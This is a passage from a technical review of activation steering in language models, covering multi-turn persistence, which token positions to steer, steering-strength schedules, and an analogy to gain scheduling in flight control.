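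Recomputing the vector as the conversation grows may not help. When Bigelow and colleagues built vectors from prompts that already contained examples, a single example sharply changed the vector's direction. The new vectors steered less effectively than the original when scaled to the same length. The researchers call this counterintuitive and don't have an explanation.

### Leaving the steering on for many turns

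Bigelow and colleagues took the examples in their contexts from existing datasets, but in ordinary use a steered model also has to continue from its own steered replies. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues tested this over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). They steered towards five concepts, including islands, mathematics and negative reviews of art, in 30 conversations per method. After the opening request, the user sent a fixed series of follow-ups that referred back to earlier replies without naming a subject.

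A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vector addition | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
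| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No steering | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

The combined scores in the last column fell for both standard vector addition and the system prompt, but the other columns show different causes. Standard addition, which uses a difference-in-means vector, kept the concept, but the model fell into repetition and lost its fluency. With the system prompt, the text stayed fluent but expressed the concept less. Linear-AcT, which passes activations through a fitted linear function instead of adding a constant, lost a little of both. If a controller responded to standard addition's falling combined score by steering harder, it would probably make the text worse.

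The paper's method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, starts from the difference between the target concept's average activation and the average across all the concepts. It then removes the parts of this vector that lie along directions in which other concepts vary more than the target does, with the aim of filtering out incidental differences in topic or style. The result is still one fixed vector, added in the same way as the standard one, so most of the gap between 10% and 80% comes from a better vector and not from any response to the model's state.

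The comparison has some weaknesses. Xenos and colleagues chose each method's settings on the first turn, when the standard vector was already producing many disfluent replies. A weaker setting might have lasted longer. The new method also had more settings to tune. In a separate human study, the judge's fluency scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.19, partly because people gave most replies full marks. Still, a fall from 65% to 13% is too large to dismiss as noise in the judging.

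The concept scores may also overstate how well steering persists. Once a reply is full of references to islands, a follow-up that refers back to it encourages the model to mention them again, even if the vector no longer has much effect. Turning steering off after the first few turns would show how much the concept persists because of the earlier text alone.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Its system prompts told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. The paper compared fixed addition with two methods that change an activation only if its score along the steering direction falls below a threshold. All three restored honesty over 5 turns and compassion over 10, but in the 10-turn test, coherence declined only under fixed addition. In both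 tests, the model also repeated earlier sentences and phrases most under fixed addition. Even unsteered models repeat themselves more as a conversation gets longer, so the difference between methods is more informative than the increase in repetition over turns.

These results favor state-dependent steering, but its effect can still fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small add-on network that chooses the steering edit for each token from the current activation, a written instruction and the desired level of adherence. Its multi-turn test put ten unrelated requests into one conversation and gave the concept only once. DIAL's concept score, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 1.55 in turn 1 to 1.13 in turn 2 and 0.69 in turn 10. Over turns 2 to 10, it scored 0.65 lower than on the same requests asked separately, so harder requests don't explain the decline.

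The likely cause is that DIAL had trained only on single-turn responses. Adding one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the training requests largely removed the decline. The overall score, which combines the concept with fluency and relevance to the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original version's score had fallen to 0.75 by the end. Training took 12 GPU-hours instead of 4. A controller's rule can therefore become less suitable as the context grows, just as a fixed strength can, but including long contexts in the training data can prevent much of this.

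When the instruction appeared only in the first message, prompting's effect faded faster than DIAL's. The prompting score fell from 1.44 in the first turn to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth. This fall was much steeper than the system prompt's in the 20-turn test, perhaps because each new request changed the subject. But when the researchers repeated the instruction in every message, prompting scored 1.27 in the tenth turn, and 1.62 when combined with DIAL. Operators can repeat an instruction, so a prompt given once is a weak baseline for steering that acts on every token.

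### Whether steered states build up in the cache

Adding a fixed steering vector may make a model's text less fluent over time, because each addition acts on top of the cached keys and values that earlier additions altered. Belitsky and colleagues warn that this effect can compound, but they base the warning on how transformers work, not on a measurement of how much the effect grows.

Vitenko measured the effect of a vector that acts only at paragraph breaks and found that it neither faded nor built up over a conversation. Steering 3–5% of tokens left edited states in the cache, but these changed later tokens very little. This result may not apply to methods that steer every token, because almost everything the model reads from its own replies then comes from altered activations.

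The repetition may also come from the text already in the conversation, since a model that has written the same sentence three times is likely to write it again, even if its cache was computed without steering. Xenos and colleagues kept the steered cache throughout each conversation, so their results can't separate the two causes. An experimenter could separate them by rebuilding the cache from the text before each turn with steering off, then turning steering back on for the reply. If the fluency recovered, the cached states would be the cause, and clearing them would be a remedy. If the repetition continued, the text would be the cause, and the operator would have to prevent it by steering less in the earlier turns.

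## Which token positions to steer, and for how long

An operator can steer less by lowering the strength or by adding the vector at fewer tokens. Choosing the tokens in advance doesn't require measuring the model's state, so there is less reason to use a feedback controller the better this choice works.

### Where a push acts and where researchers measure it

A transformer uses the activation at each token to choose the next one. Steering the last prompt token therefore directly affects the first token of the answer, and steering a generated token directly affects the token after it. Steering an earlier prompt token can affect the answer only through the key–value cache.

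Some experiments steer and measure at the same token position. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies the vector only at the last prompt token. It then measures the next-token score of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer the user suggested. Tan and colleagues also steered at the last prompt token and measured the next-token prediction. Neither experiment can show how long an effect lasts.

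Steering can again raise a probe's score by arithmetic alone when the measurement is taken further along. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, avoid this by feeding the finished text back into the model with steering off and running their probes on that second pass, so the probes can detect only the effects of steering that appear in the text.

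### The same strength is a different dose at different positions

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added difference-in-means vectors at four sets of positions in two chat models. For each set, they looked for the upper limit on usable strength, which is the lowest strength at which most answers began to turn into nonsense or heavy repetition.

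| Steered tokens | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Attention explains much of the gap between the first two rows. It averages over earlier tokens, so the unsteered ones dilute a push at a single position. If the prompt has 20 tokens and a later token attends to them equally, a push of 50 at one of them moves the average by 50/20 = 2.5 units. A push of only 5 at all 20 moves it by 5 units, twice as far.

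The limit for generated tokens is harder to explain. Thirty-two pushes of 50 add up to 1,600, yet Gemma tolerated them about as well as a single push of 50. The cached prompt stays unsteered, which may keep the answer on track. Gao and colleagues also stopped every answer at 32 tokens, which leaves little time for gradual damage to show. The limits are round numbers, so placements that share a limit may still differ somewhat.

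Comparing two placements at the same strength therefore mostly compares doses. Strengths don't carry over between models either. Klerings and colleagues needed strengths of 5 to 25 on Llama 3.1 8B but 100 to 250 on Qwen 2.5 7B, whose activation vectors are generally longer.

### A push has to arrive before the decision

Klerings and colleagues steered verb tense, which has the advantage that we can see exactly where in a sentence the model commits to it. In one task, the prompt contained examples of sentences being repeated, and the model had to repeat a new one, "It is snowing." The researchers pushed towards the past tense at different positions in Llama 3.1 8B:

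| Steered position | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| End of the sentence in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |
| Newest token at every step | It was a day |

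To change a response that begins "It is" to "It was", steering has to act on the activation at "It", which determines the tense of the verb that follows. Steering only at the final prompt token is too early, because that activation only selects "It", which has no tense, and steering after the model has written "is" is too late. Steering at every step does change the tense, but it also disrupts the sentence.

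Steering the prompt's verbs probably works because the model attends to them when it copies the sentence. In a second task, the model had to rewrite a sentence in another tense. Steering the prompt never worked there, but steering during generation could work.

This case study is small, with two tenses and three examples per task. Some of the failures may also be due to weak steering, since a single position can need a much higher steering strength than a whole prompt. Still, the study shows that the same vector can succeed, do nothing or damage the text on the same input, depending only on where it is applied.

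The damage from steering at every step is easier to see in open-ended writing. Klerings and colleagues worded a request for a random sentence in three ways and steered Llama's answers towards the present tense. All three answers began "I am a 25-year-old", so the steering had determined their subject as well as their tense.

An operator can search for a good position. In *PIXEL*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) first look for the layers where steering at the end of the prompt helps most, then try the last prompt token and its two neighbors and keep the best of the three. This search can't find a much later position, which would work better for steering a verb in the middle of a long sentence.

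### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu tested how much of the usual steering an operator can leave out. Their method, Prefix Steering, usually steers one or five positions, starting with the final prompt token, and then stops abruptly. They compared it with no steering, a written instruction, and full steering, which continues to the end of the answer.

The experiments used four models, Qwen3 at 1.7B and 14B parameters and OLMo 3 at 7B and 32B, on five tasks. The target behaviors in three tasks were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. The other two tasks involved math problems, with the final answer to be given in a LaTeX box in one and in plain text in the other. A language model judged whether each response showed the target behavior. Capability was accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, for the first three tasks and on the math problems themselves for the other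 two.

The steering vectors were differences in means. Zhu and Zhu tried nine layers and four strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation. Using 50 tuning examples, they chose the combination that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability. Full and prefix steering used the same layer. They also repeated the tests with COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the steering vector without changing the activation's length.

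Steering only a short prefix often kept much of full steering's control and preserved more capability, though full steering achieved more control in some cases. For refusals on OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer increased control slightly but reduced exam accuracy by a larger amount.

How steering compared with a written instruction depended on the task. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave more control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

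The formatting tasks are the best evidence that brief steering can have a lasting effect. In these tasks, the model reasons first and writes its final answer at the end of a response of up to 4,096 tokens. Steering only at the start still affected how the model wrote that answer.

The strength grid is a weakness because neighboring strengths differ by a factor of ten. The best constant for full steering and the best strength for a prefix could each easily fall between two tested values. With so few points, small differences between the trade-off curves don't mean much.

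### Trading positions for strength

Zhu and Zhu give a mathematical reason why steering one position might be enough. An attention head reads earlier tokens through their keys and values, and steering a token changes both. Under certain conditions, steering one existing token can give the head exactly the output it would have had if the operator had added another token to the prompt, so in this limited sense steering can imitate an instruction.

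The proof covers one head in one layer and holds the other activations fixed. There may be no single steering vector that works for every head at once. The match also holds only for some of the later activations that might attend to the steered token, and steering more tokens can shrink this set. On OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch generally grew as more tokens were steered, so adding the same vector at more positions doesn't necessarily make its effect more robust.

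A second result gives an exchange rate. Suppose full steering adds λ times the vector at every position in a set S, and an operator wants to replace this with one push of strength β at position j. The best match is near

β* = λ × (sum of aᵢ over all positions i in S) / aⱼ

where aᵢ is the attention weight on position i before steering. If five steered tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, they sum to 0.3. Replacing all five pushes with one at the first token requires a strength of 0.3/0.1 = 3 times λ.

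The replacement is exact if the push leaves the attention weights unchanged. Otherwise, the error is bounded by a quantity proportional to

|q · (W_K r)| / √d

where q is the query of the token doing the reading, W_K r is the change that the vector r makes to a key, and d is the length of the key. The error is small when the push barely changes how well the steered tokens match the query. Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples by comparing single pushes with steering at 128 positions. Of the strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average difference in the head's output.

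β* depends on how much attention each later token pays to the steered positions, so it changes as the answer grows. If attention were spread evenly, one push would have to be 128 times λ to match full steering over 128 tokens and 512 times λ to match it over 512. A single push of fixed size therefore falls further behind full steering in a long answer.

This may not be a drawback, since matching full steering could also mean matching its harm. For this reason, Zhu and Zhu chose their strengths based on behavior rather than the formula. The formula also omits full steering's direct effect on the activation from which the model predicts the next token.

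### How a brief push can last

After steering stops, its influence can continue through the text or through the cache, and the experiments with Prefix Steering don't distinguish between the two. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, a single push leads the model to write "Sorry" and then refuse. The text alone could explain this, since a model rarely complies after opening with an apology. In the formatting tasks, the reasoning between the push and the formatted output need not mention the format. This makes the cache a more plausible route, although the push may also have changed the style of the reasoning, which could carry the effect through the text.

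Belitsky and colleagues edit the cache only once, and the edit can influence the first new word only through attention. Their result therefore shows that the cache can at least start an effect. After that, the words also differ, so later words are influenced by both the edited cache and the changed text, and the two effects are mixed again.

Here too, rebuilding the cache with steering off would separate the effect of the steered cache from that of the steered text, because only the text would still reflect the steering. The reverse test keeps the steered cache entries for the prompt but replaces the words generated under steering with those of an unsteered answer.

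In a related test of the method that adds a vector at paragraph breaks to shorten a model's reasoning, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with steering and once without. The text was identical both times, so any difference had to come from the activations.

The median token right after a steered paragraph break was 793 times as likely with steering as without. Steering could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and their median ratio was 1.00, with 99.1% of the ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. This result may not apply to Prefix Steering, because later tokens may attend far more to the end of the prompt than to a paragraph break.

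### Timetables and adaptive rules

The simplest schedule based on token count is to steer a prefix and then stop abruptly, but the strength can also fade. The table compares five schedules, where t = 0 is the last prompt token and c₀ is the starting strength. The last column gives the sum of the strengths over the first 512 positions, in multiples of c₀.

| Timetable | Strength at token t | Left at t = 8 | Left at t = 128 | Total |
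|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | c₀ | 100% | 100% | 512 |
| Linear decay | c₀ × max(1 − t/K, 0) | 98% | 75% | 257 |
| Exponential decay | c₀ × e^(−t/τ) | 94% | 37% | 126 |
| Five-token prefix | c₀ while t < 5, then 0 | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Power-law decay | c₀ / (1 + ωt)ᵏ | 0.1% | almost 0% | 1.2 |

The figures use K = 512, τ = 128, ω = 1 and k = 3. Zhu and Zhu used this value of τ; the other values are illustrative. Decaying schedules can differ a hundredfold in how much steering they apply.

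The power law comes from *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025), which steers with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate directions. At a constant strength, these features often made the model repeat a single word. For math problems, Xie therefore lowered the strength from 400 or 600 to about 1 within eight or nine tokens. In total, this steering is close to a one-token prefix, and it was enough to start step-by-step reasoning.

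Xie kept the steering strength constant for instructions about form. One of these tasks was to write everything in lowercase, which the model can violate at any word. Constant steering with a difference-in-means vector produced all-lowercase text in 96% of cases without any instruction, compared with 80% for the instruction alone. Xie took the constant strength from earlier work, so we don't know whether a decaying strength would have done as well.

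Zhu and Zhu compared several ways of steering OLMo 3 7B on all five tasks. They steered only the first one or five tokens, steered at constant strength throughout, reduced the strength linearly or exponentially, or used one of two adaptive rules. DAS steers harder when steering would change the next-token probabilities more, and ACT steers harder when a probe detects less of the trait.

Steering five tokens gave more control than steering one, but generally preserved less capability. Several of the other policies gave more control in some settings, but none consistently beat the short prefixes on both measures. Zhu and Zhu note that DAS tends to concentrate its steering early in the answer, so the adaptive rule may end up close to steering a prefix.

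This is the main challenge so far to the fourth premise, that state-dependent steering beats fixed steering for the same loss of capability. A controller now has to beat a method that measures nothing and steers almost none of the answer. If it beats only constant steering at every token, its advantage may come from steering less rather than from choosing when to steer.

However, the comparison wasn't entirely fair to the adaptive rules. The prefixes used strengths selected on OLMo's tuning examples, while DAS and ACT kept the main settings from their original papers. Suitable strengths can differ tenfold between models, so either rule might have done better with tuning.

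The tests also covered only single exchanges, with responses of up to 512 tokens for the tone tasks, and each task asked for one behavior throughout. Zhu and Zhu list longer texts and tasks that need control at several stages as open questions. Steering that works like an instruction may also weaken over a long conversation, as the system prompt did in Xenos and colleagues' 20-turn test.

### Steering again at every paragraph

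A reasoning model's doubt needs control at many stages, because the model can write "Wait" at the start of any paragraph, even when the previous ones went smoothly. Vitenko used 120 mostly grade-school math questions to test whether steering at every paragraph break, about 36 times per answer, would keep working over a long answer. The table gives the share of paragraphs that began with a sign of doubt.

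| Paragraphs | No steering | Steering vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Steering removed 99–100% of the detected doubt at every stage, up to the 50th paragraph. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the activations. The steered answers showed no sign of accumulating damage. They became less repetitive as they went on, and their paragraphs stayed about the same length.

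The result looks a little better than it is, for two reasons. The detector matches English words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", so it misses doubts expressed in other ways or other languages. The smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its steered attempts at competition problems. Steering also shortens answers, so the later rows probably contain fewer steered paragraphs than unsteered ones.

A lasting effect can reduce accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, the steered model's accuracy didn't change at the easiest level but fell by 8.2 percentage points at the hardest. The vector suppressed the model's checks just as reliably on the hardest problems, and accuracy may have fallen because some of those checks would have caught mistakes.

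Vitenko also varied when steering began. Starting at the first paragraph break cut the length of answers by 49%, and waiting until 1,024 tokens had passed still cut it by 44%. Steering the opening of the answer is therefore not essential for reducing length, though it seems to be for tone. Vitenko doesn't report the opposite test, in which steering stops after the first few paragraphs, so we can't say whether all 36 pushes are necessary.

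*Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) also steers intermittently, editing the last token of each reasoning step. It removes the part of the activation that lies along the steering direction and rescales the result to the activation's original length, so there is no steering strength to tune.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers each token independently with probability p to reduce toxicity or add emotion. Across two model families, steering a fraction of the tokens kept most of the effect of steering them all and harmed fluency less. The best strength rose as p fell, as expected from the trade-off between how many positions are steered and how strongly. Random timing is a useful baseline for a controller, since a controller that skips half the tokens should do better than skipping half at random.

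### Effects that fade, persist or build up

A simple model helps to reconcile these results. Let x be the effect of steering at some token, u the size of each new push, and ρ the fraction of the effect that survives to the next token:

next x = ρx + u

| ρ | Effect 50 tokens after a single push of 1 | Effect after 50 consecutive pushes of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 |

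When ρ is 0, an effect neither lasts nor builds up, so the operator has to repeat the push whenever the effect is needed. When ρ is 1, a single push lasts indefinitely, and repeating it at every token gives 50 times the intended effect. Real models aren't linear, and the probability of a behavior levels off as steering gets stronger, but longer-lasting effects should still build up more when the push is repeated.

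The value of ρ seems to depend on how often the model makes the relevant decision. The model largely settles an answer's tone in the opening words, and the rest of the text maintains it. It chooses tense again at each verb, and whether to express doubt at each new paragraph. Steering tense at the final prompt token no longer helped one word later. The cache carried almost none of the effect of steering toward doubt from one paragraph break to the next, although a run of confident paragraphs might itself discourage doubt.

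The trait and the damage can also have different values of ρ. In the 20-turn test, constant steering kept the concept at about the same level while fluency collapsed. Steering only as often as needed to maintain the trait might avoid some of that damage, if the damage comes from the steering itself and not from repetition already in the text.

An operator could estimate ρ by steering for a few tokens, stopping, and then scoring the trait at regular intervals. Zhu and Zhu gave each response a single score, so their results show that effects can last but not how quickly they fade. A schedule can reapply steering at fixed intervals if the effect fades regularly; otherwise, a controller has to measure the fading.

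## What gain scheduling is and what it requires

The same control input can affect an aircraft very differently at different speeds. The elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, tips the nose up or down. At a given angle, the force on it is proportional to dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the airspeed. Doubling the airspeed therefore quadruples the force, and climbing into thinner air reduces it. An autopilot whose one fixed setting works well at landing speed would overcorrect at cruising speed.

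Gain scheduling changes a controller's settings, called gains, according to measured conditions. *Research on gain scheduling* (Rugh and Shamma, 2000) describes early uses in flight control and car engines. *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants* (Shamma and Athans) notes that it also works in submarines and jet engines, but usually without any mathematical guarantee, so designers rely on extensive simulation.

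### Designing a schedule

*Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, by Leith and Leithead, describes the classical procedure. For an aircraft, engineers choose a set of operating points, steady conditions such as level flight at a certain speed and altitude. At each one, they approximate the aircraft's response with linear equations, which are accurate only near that condition, and design a controller for those equations. In flight, sensors measure the scheduling variables (here airspeed and altitude), and the software interpolates between the controller settings for the nearest operating points. *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives an example with four operating conditions, marked on a chart that runs to Mach 2.4 and 80,000 feet, and a pitch controller whose gains vary with airspeed and height.

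If the right gain is 0.8 at 400 km/h, it is 0.2 at 800 km/h, where the elevator is four times as powerful. Linear interpolation gives 0.5 at 600 km/h, but the correct value is 0.36. Leith and Leithead found little theory to support linear interpolation, but engineers commonly use it and add operating points until the results are good enough.

A gain-scheduled autopilot can tolerate a gain that is 40% too high because it also uses feedback. It keeps comparing the aircraft's motion with the pilot's command, so the wrong gain mostly changes how sharply it corrects an error. Scheduled steering has no target to compare its effect with, so nothing corrects a strength that is 40% too high, and the effect is about 40% too large.

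In *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems*, Shamma and Athans (1988) turn two rules of thumb into mathematical conditions. One is that the scheduling variable should capture the system's nonlinearities, which it does completely if the system behaves linearly whenever that variable stays constant. In a schedule of settings, two situations with the same value of that variable should therefore need the same setting.

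The other rule is that the scheduling variable should vary slowly compared with the system's responses. Engineers design each local controller as though conditions were constant, so the design is reliable only if conditions change little while the controller is acting. Leith and Leithead add that slow variation keeps the system close to its operating points, where the linear equations are accurate.

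### Why good settings can fail in combination

A controller can be stable at every operating point and still become unstable while moving between them. Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe an aircraft's deviation from steady flight, and the controller has two settings:

Setting A: next x = 2y, next y = 0

Setting B: next x = 0, next y = 2x

The table shows (x, y) after a disturbance.

| Step | A only | B only | A and B in turn |
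|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 16) |

Either setting alone removes the deviation within two steps, although the deviation may double first. If the controller switches at every step, the deviation keeps growing because neither setting stays on for the second step needed to remove it. Switching every two steps would remove the deviation.

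Shamma and Athans explain this kind of instability in the same way, and they calculate how slowly conditions must change to rule it out. They write the deviation's dynamics as dx/dt = A(t)x, where the matrix A changes with the conditions. Suppose that if A stopped changing at any moment, the deviation would be at most m·e^(−λt) times its starting size after a time t. Here λ is the rate of decay and m is the largest temporary growth. If A never changes faster than

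L = (λ − η)² / (4m ln m)

then the deviation in the changing system is at most m·e^(−ηt) times its starting size, for any η between 0 and λ. With λ = 1 and η = 0.5, the limit is 0.045 when m is 2 but only 0.0027 when m is 10. A system prone to large temporary growth therefore needs much slower changes. If m is 1, there is no temporary growth to accumulate and the conditions can change at any speed.

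The formula limits how fast the conditions can change but not how far, so a schedule can cover a wide range of conditions. A system that exceeds the limit may still be stable. Leith and Leithead note that designers often cite results of this kind but rarely calculate the limit for their own system.

Bernhardsson and Åström present a simulated system that behaves like a weight on a spring. The controller responds well at every constant stiffness, but the system becomes unstable when the stiffness rises and falls at about twice the natural frequency. A child can build up a swing's motion in a similar way, by standing and crouching twice per cycle.

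Shamma and Athans (1992), in *Gain Scheduling: Potential Hazards and Possible Remedies*, argue that ordinary gain scheduling is necessarily limited to slow variation. One remedy is to measure how fast the scheduling variable is changing as well as its value. Rugh (1995), in *Gain Scheduling For Robust Linear Controllers*, reports substantial improvements from this in worked examples. When time moves in steps, the controller can use past readings instead of a rate. A language model generates text in steps, so a steering controller could store its last few readings and respond to a sudden jump, but only after the jump appeared.

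### When the controller moves its own scheduling variable

If a controller's actions change the scheduling variable, the schedule creates a feedback loop that the designers may not have intended. An autopilot, for example, can't change the density of the air, but it does affect the aircraft's speed. If its settings depend on speed, an action that changes the speed also changes the settings, which then change the next action.

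MathWorks' *Hidden Couplings in Gain-Scheduled Control* demonstrates this with an example from Rugh and Shamma's article. The controller responds to the current error and to a running total of past errors, with gains that depend on the system's output. One version multiplies each error by the gain before adding it to the total, while another adds up the errors first and then multiplies the total by the gain. The two versions are identical when the output is constant. But when the target jumped to 0.7, the version that multiplies the total kept oscillating, because every change in the output rescaled the whole total. Basing the gains on the target instead of the output stopped the oscillation, since the controller doesn't affect the target.

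Steering can create the same kind of loop. In the two-number politeness example, a push of strength 0.5 raised a sentence's score from 2.0 to 4.5. Suppose a rule applies this push whenever the last reading was below 4, and each push affects only the next reading. The readings would alternate between 2.0 and 4.5, and the steering would switch on at one token and off at the next, even if nothing in the conversation had changed.

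Reading the probe below the steered layer avoids most of this. Steering doesn't alter the cache at that depth, so earlier steering can affect the probe only through the words the model has written. A reading taken at the end of the user's first message, before any steering, avoids the loop altogether. This is the closest equivalent to scheduling on the target, but the reading can't reflect anything that happens later.

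Another solution is to control the scheduling variable. Shamma and Cloutier's missile autopilot schedules on the angle of attack and also controls it with an inner feedback loop. In a language model, this would mean holding the probe reading at a setpoint, which is feedback steering.

### The terms applied to a language model

| Term | Aircraft | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating point | Level flight at one speed and altitude | A type of context, such as a factual question or a role-play |
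| Gain | Elevator movement per unit of error | Steering strength |
| Scheduling variable | Airspeed and altitude | A measurement that predicts the vector's effect |
| Capturing the nonlinearity | Same airspeed and altitude, same response | Same reading, same effect from a push |
| Slow variation | Conditions change little while the aircraft settles | The context changes little while a push still has an effect |

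The comparison is weakest for operating points, because a language model's activations change with every token, whereas an aircraft can hold level flight for hours. Skifstad and colleagues use the nearest equivalent, a representative path of activations through the layers, and approximate each layer's response near that path. Leith and Leithead warn that a controller designed around a path is reliable only close to it. They found no established way to combine controllers designed around several paths, although engineers do combine controllers designed around several operating points.

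Aircraft engineers can also usually identify the right scheduling variable from physics. They know in advance that dynamic pressure determines the force on the elevator. An operator has no comparable law for identifying which measurement determines a steering vector's effect, so the operator has to find that measurement by experiment.

How slowly the context must change depends on how long a push lasts. If 90% of a push's effect survives from each token to the next, the effect falls to a tenth after about 22 tokens. If 99% survives, this takes about 229 tokens, so a push chosen for one context could still be acting well into the next message, where it might have the opposite effect. Steering away from expressions of doubt left almost no trace in the cache, while the effect of steering tone can last through an answer, so the context should be able to change faster when steering doubt than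 when steering tone.

### Candidate scheduling variables

Token count easily meets the requirement to vary slowly, and steering can't change how many tokens have already been processed. But it captures the steering vector's effect only if contexts of the same length respond similarly to the vector, and a role-play may respond differently from a factual discussion of the same length.

**A probe reading** responds to content, but it may not predict the effect of steering. After one of Lampinen and colleagues' scripted conversations, the factuality margin for on-topic questions had flipped but the effect of steering had not, although the two measurements used different directions. An operator should therefore check that a reading predicts the effect of steering before using it to set the steering strength.

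Probe readings can also change too quickly. Role-play can shift a representation within a single message, as in the scripted argument where the margin swung with each change of speaker. Moving the probe to another layer is unlikely to help, because in Lampinen and colleagues' main conversations the reversals appeared about a third of the way through the model, where factuality first became readable, and lasted through most of the later layers.

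**Distance from calibration data** measures how much the current context differs from the examples used to build the vector or the schedule. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues use it to reduce or stop steering on unfamiliar prompts in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026). They point out that a reading along the steering direction can lead to a large push even when few similar examples support it.

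Two contexts equally far from the calibration examples could respond to the vector in opposite ways, so distance doesn't measure the vector's effect. It is more useful as a gate on another schedule, because it indicates when no data supports that schedule. Dalili and colleagues measure distance at the last prompt token, so it can't change too quickly during an answer, but it also can't detect a change that occurs there. A long conversation might also look unfamiliar only because all the calibration examples were short, and the gate would then turn steering off where it was still working.

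**A trial push** comes closest to measuring the effect itself. The operator runs the model with and without a small push, compares the next-token scores, and then sets the strength. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* describes a similar method that tries several strengths and measures how each changes the difference between two logits. *F-8C adaptive flight control extensions* describes a loose precedent in aviation, an autopilot that estimates its scheduling values statistically from flight data.

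A fresh trial at each token would reveal even a sudden reversal, but it requires extra computation and measures only the effect on the next token. Before a verb, it can show whether a push will change the tense, but before a word like "the", it may show no effect on politeness even if the push would make the rest of the answer more polite. A small trial also may not predict the effect of a large push, because the probability of a concept follows an S-shaped curve as the push gets stronger. And the operator has to know which tokens express the trait, which is easy for "Yes" and "No" but hard for a persona.

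### What a misreading costs

Suppose a push of strength 1 has an effect of 0.5 in ordinary chat, 0.25 in a technical discussion and −0.2 in a role-play, and that effects are proportional to strength. The operator wants an effect of 1 in all three contexts. A fixed strength of 2 gives effects of 1, 0.5 and −0.4. The correct schedule is 1 divided by the effect of a unit push, which gives strengths of 2, 4 and −5. The table shows what happens when the controller identifies the context correctly and when it doesn't.

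| Actual context | Read as ordinary chat (strength 2) | Read as technical (strength 4) | Read as role-play (strength −5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | **1** | 2 | −2.5 |
| Technical discussion | 0.5 | **1** | −1.25 |
| Role-play | −0.4 | −0.8 | **1** |

With correct readings, the schedule removes the variation between contexts. But misreading ordinary chat as role-play produces an effect of −2.5, which is a larger error than fixed steering makes in any context. Fixed steering would have been exactly right in ordinary chat.

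How accurate the readings must be depends on how common each context is. If all three are equally common, the best fixed strength is 2, with an average error of 0.63. A wrong reading gives the schedule an average error of 1.74, assuming that every misreading is equally likely, so the schedule does better as long as fewer than 36% of its readings are wrong. If ordinary chat makes up 90% of the traffic and the other contexts 5% each, the limit falls to about 4%. When a fixed strength already suits most conversations, a schedule can improve on it only slightly and needs a very accurate sensor to do so.

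Adding more operating points doesn't solve the problem near a reversal. According to MathWorks' *Plant Models for Gain-Scheduled Controller Tuning*, gain scheduling works best when the system's response varies smoothly between design points. Here the response could vary smoothly from 0.25 to −0.2 while the required strength did not. Halfway between them, a unit push has an effect of 0.025, so the required strength is 40, which would probably ruin the text. Interpolating between 4 and −5 gives −0.5, which has the wrong sign and almost no effect.

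An operator can limit the damage by capping the strength. With a cap of 2 in either direction, mistaking ordinary chat for role-play gives an effect of −1 instead of −2.5, but correctly identifying a role-play gives only 0.4 instead of 1. Turning steering off whenever the controller detects a role-play gives 0 in both cases.

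## Setting steering strength from the model's current state

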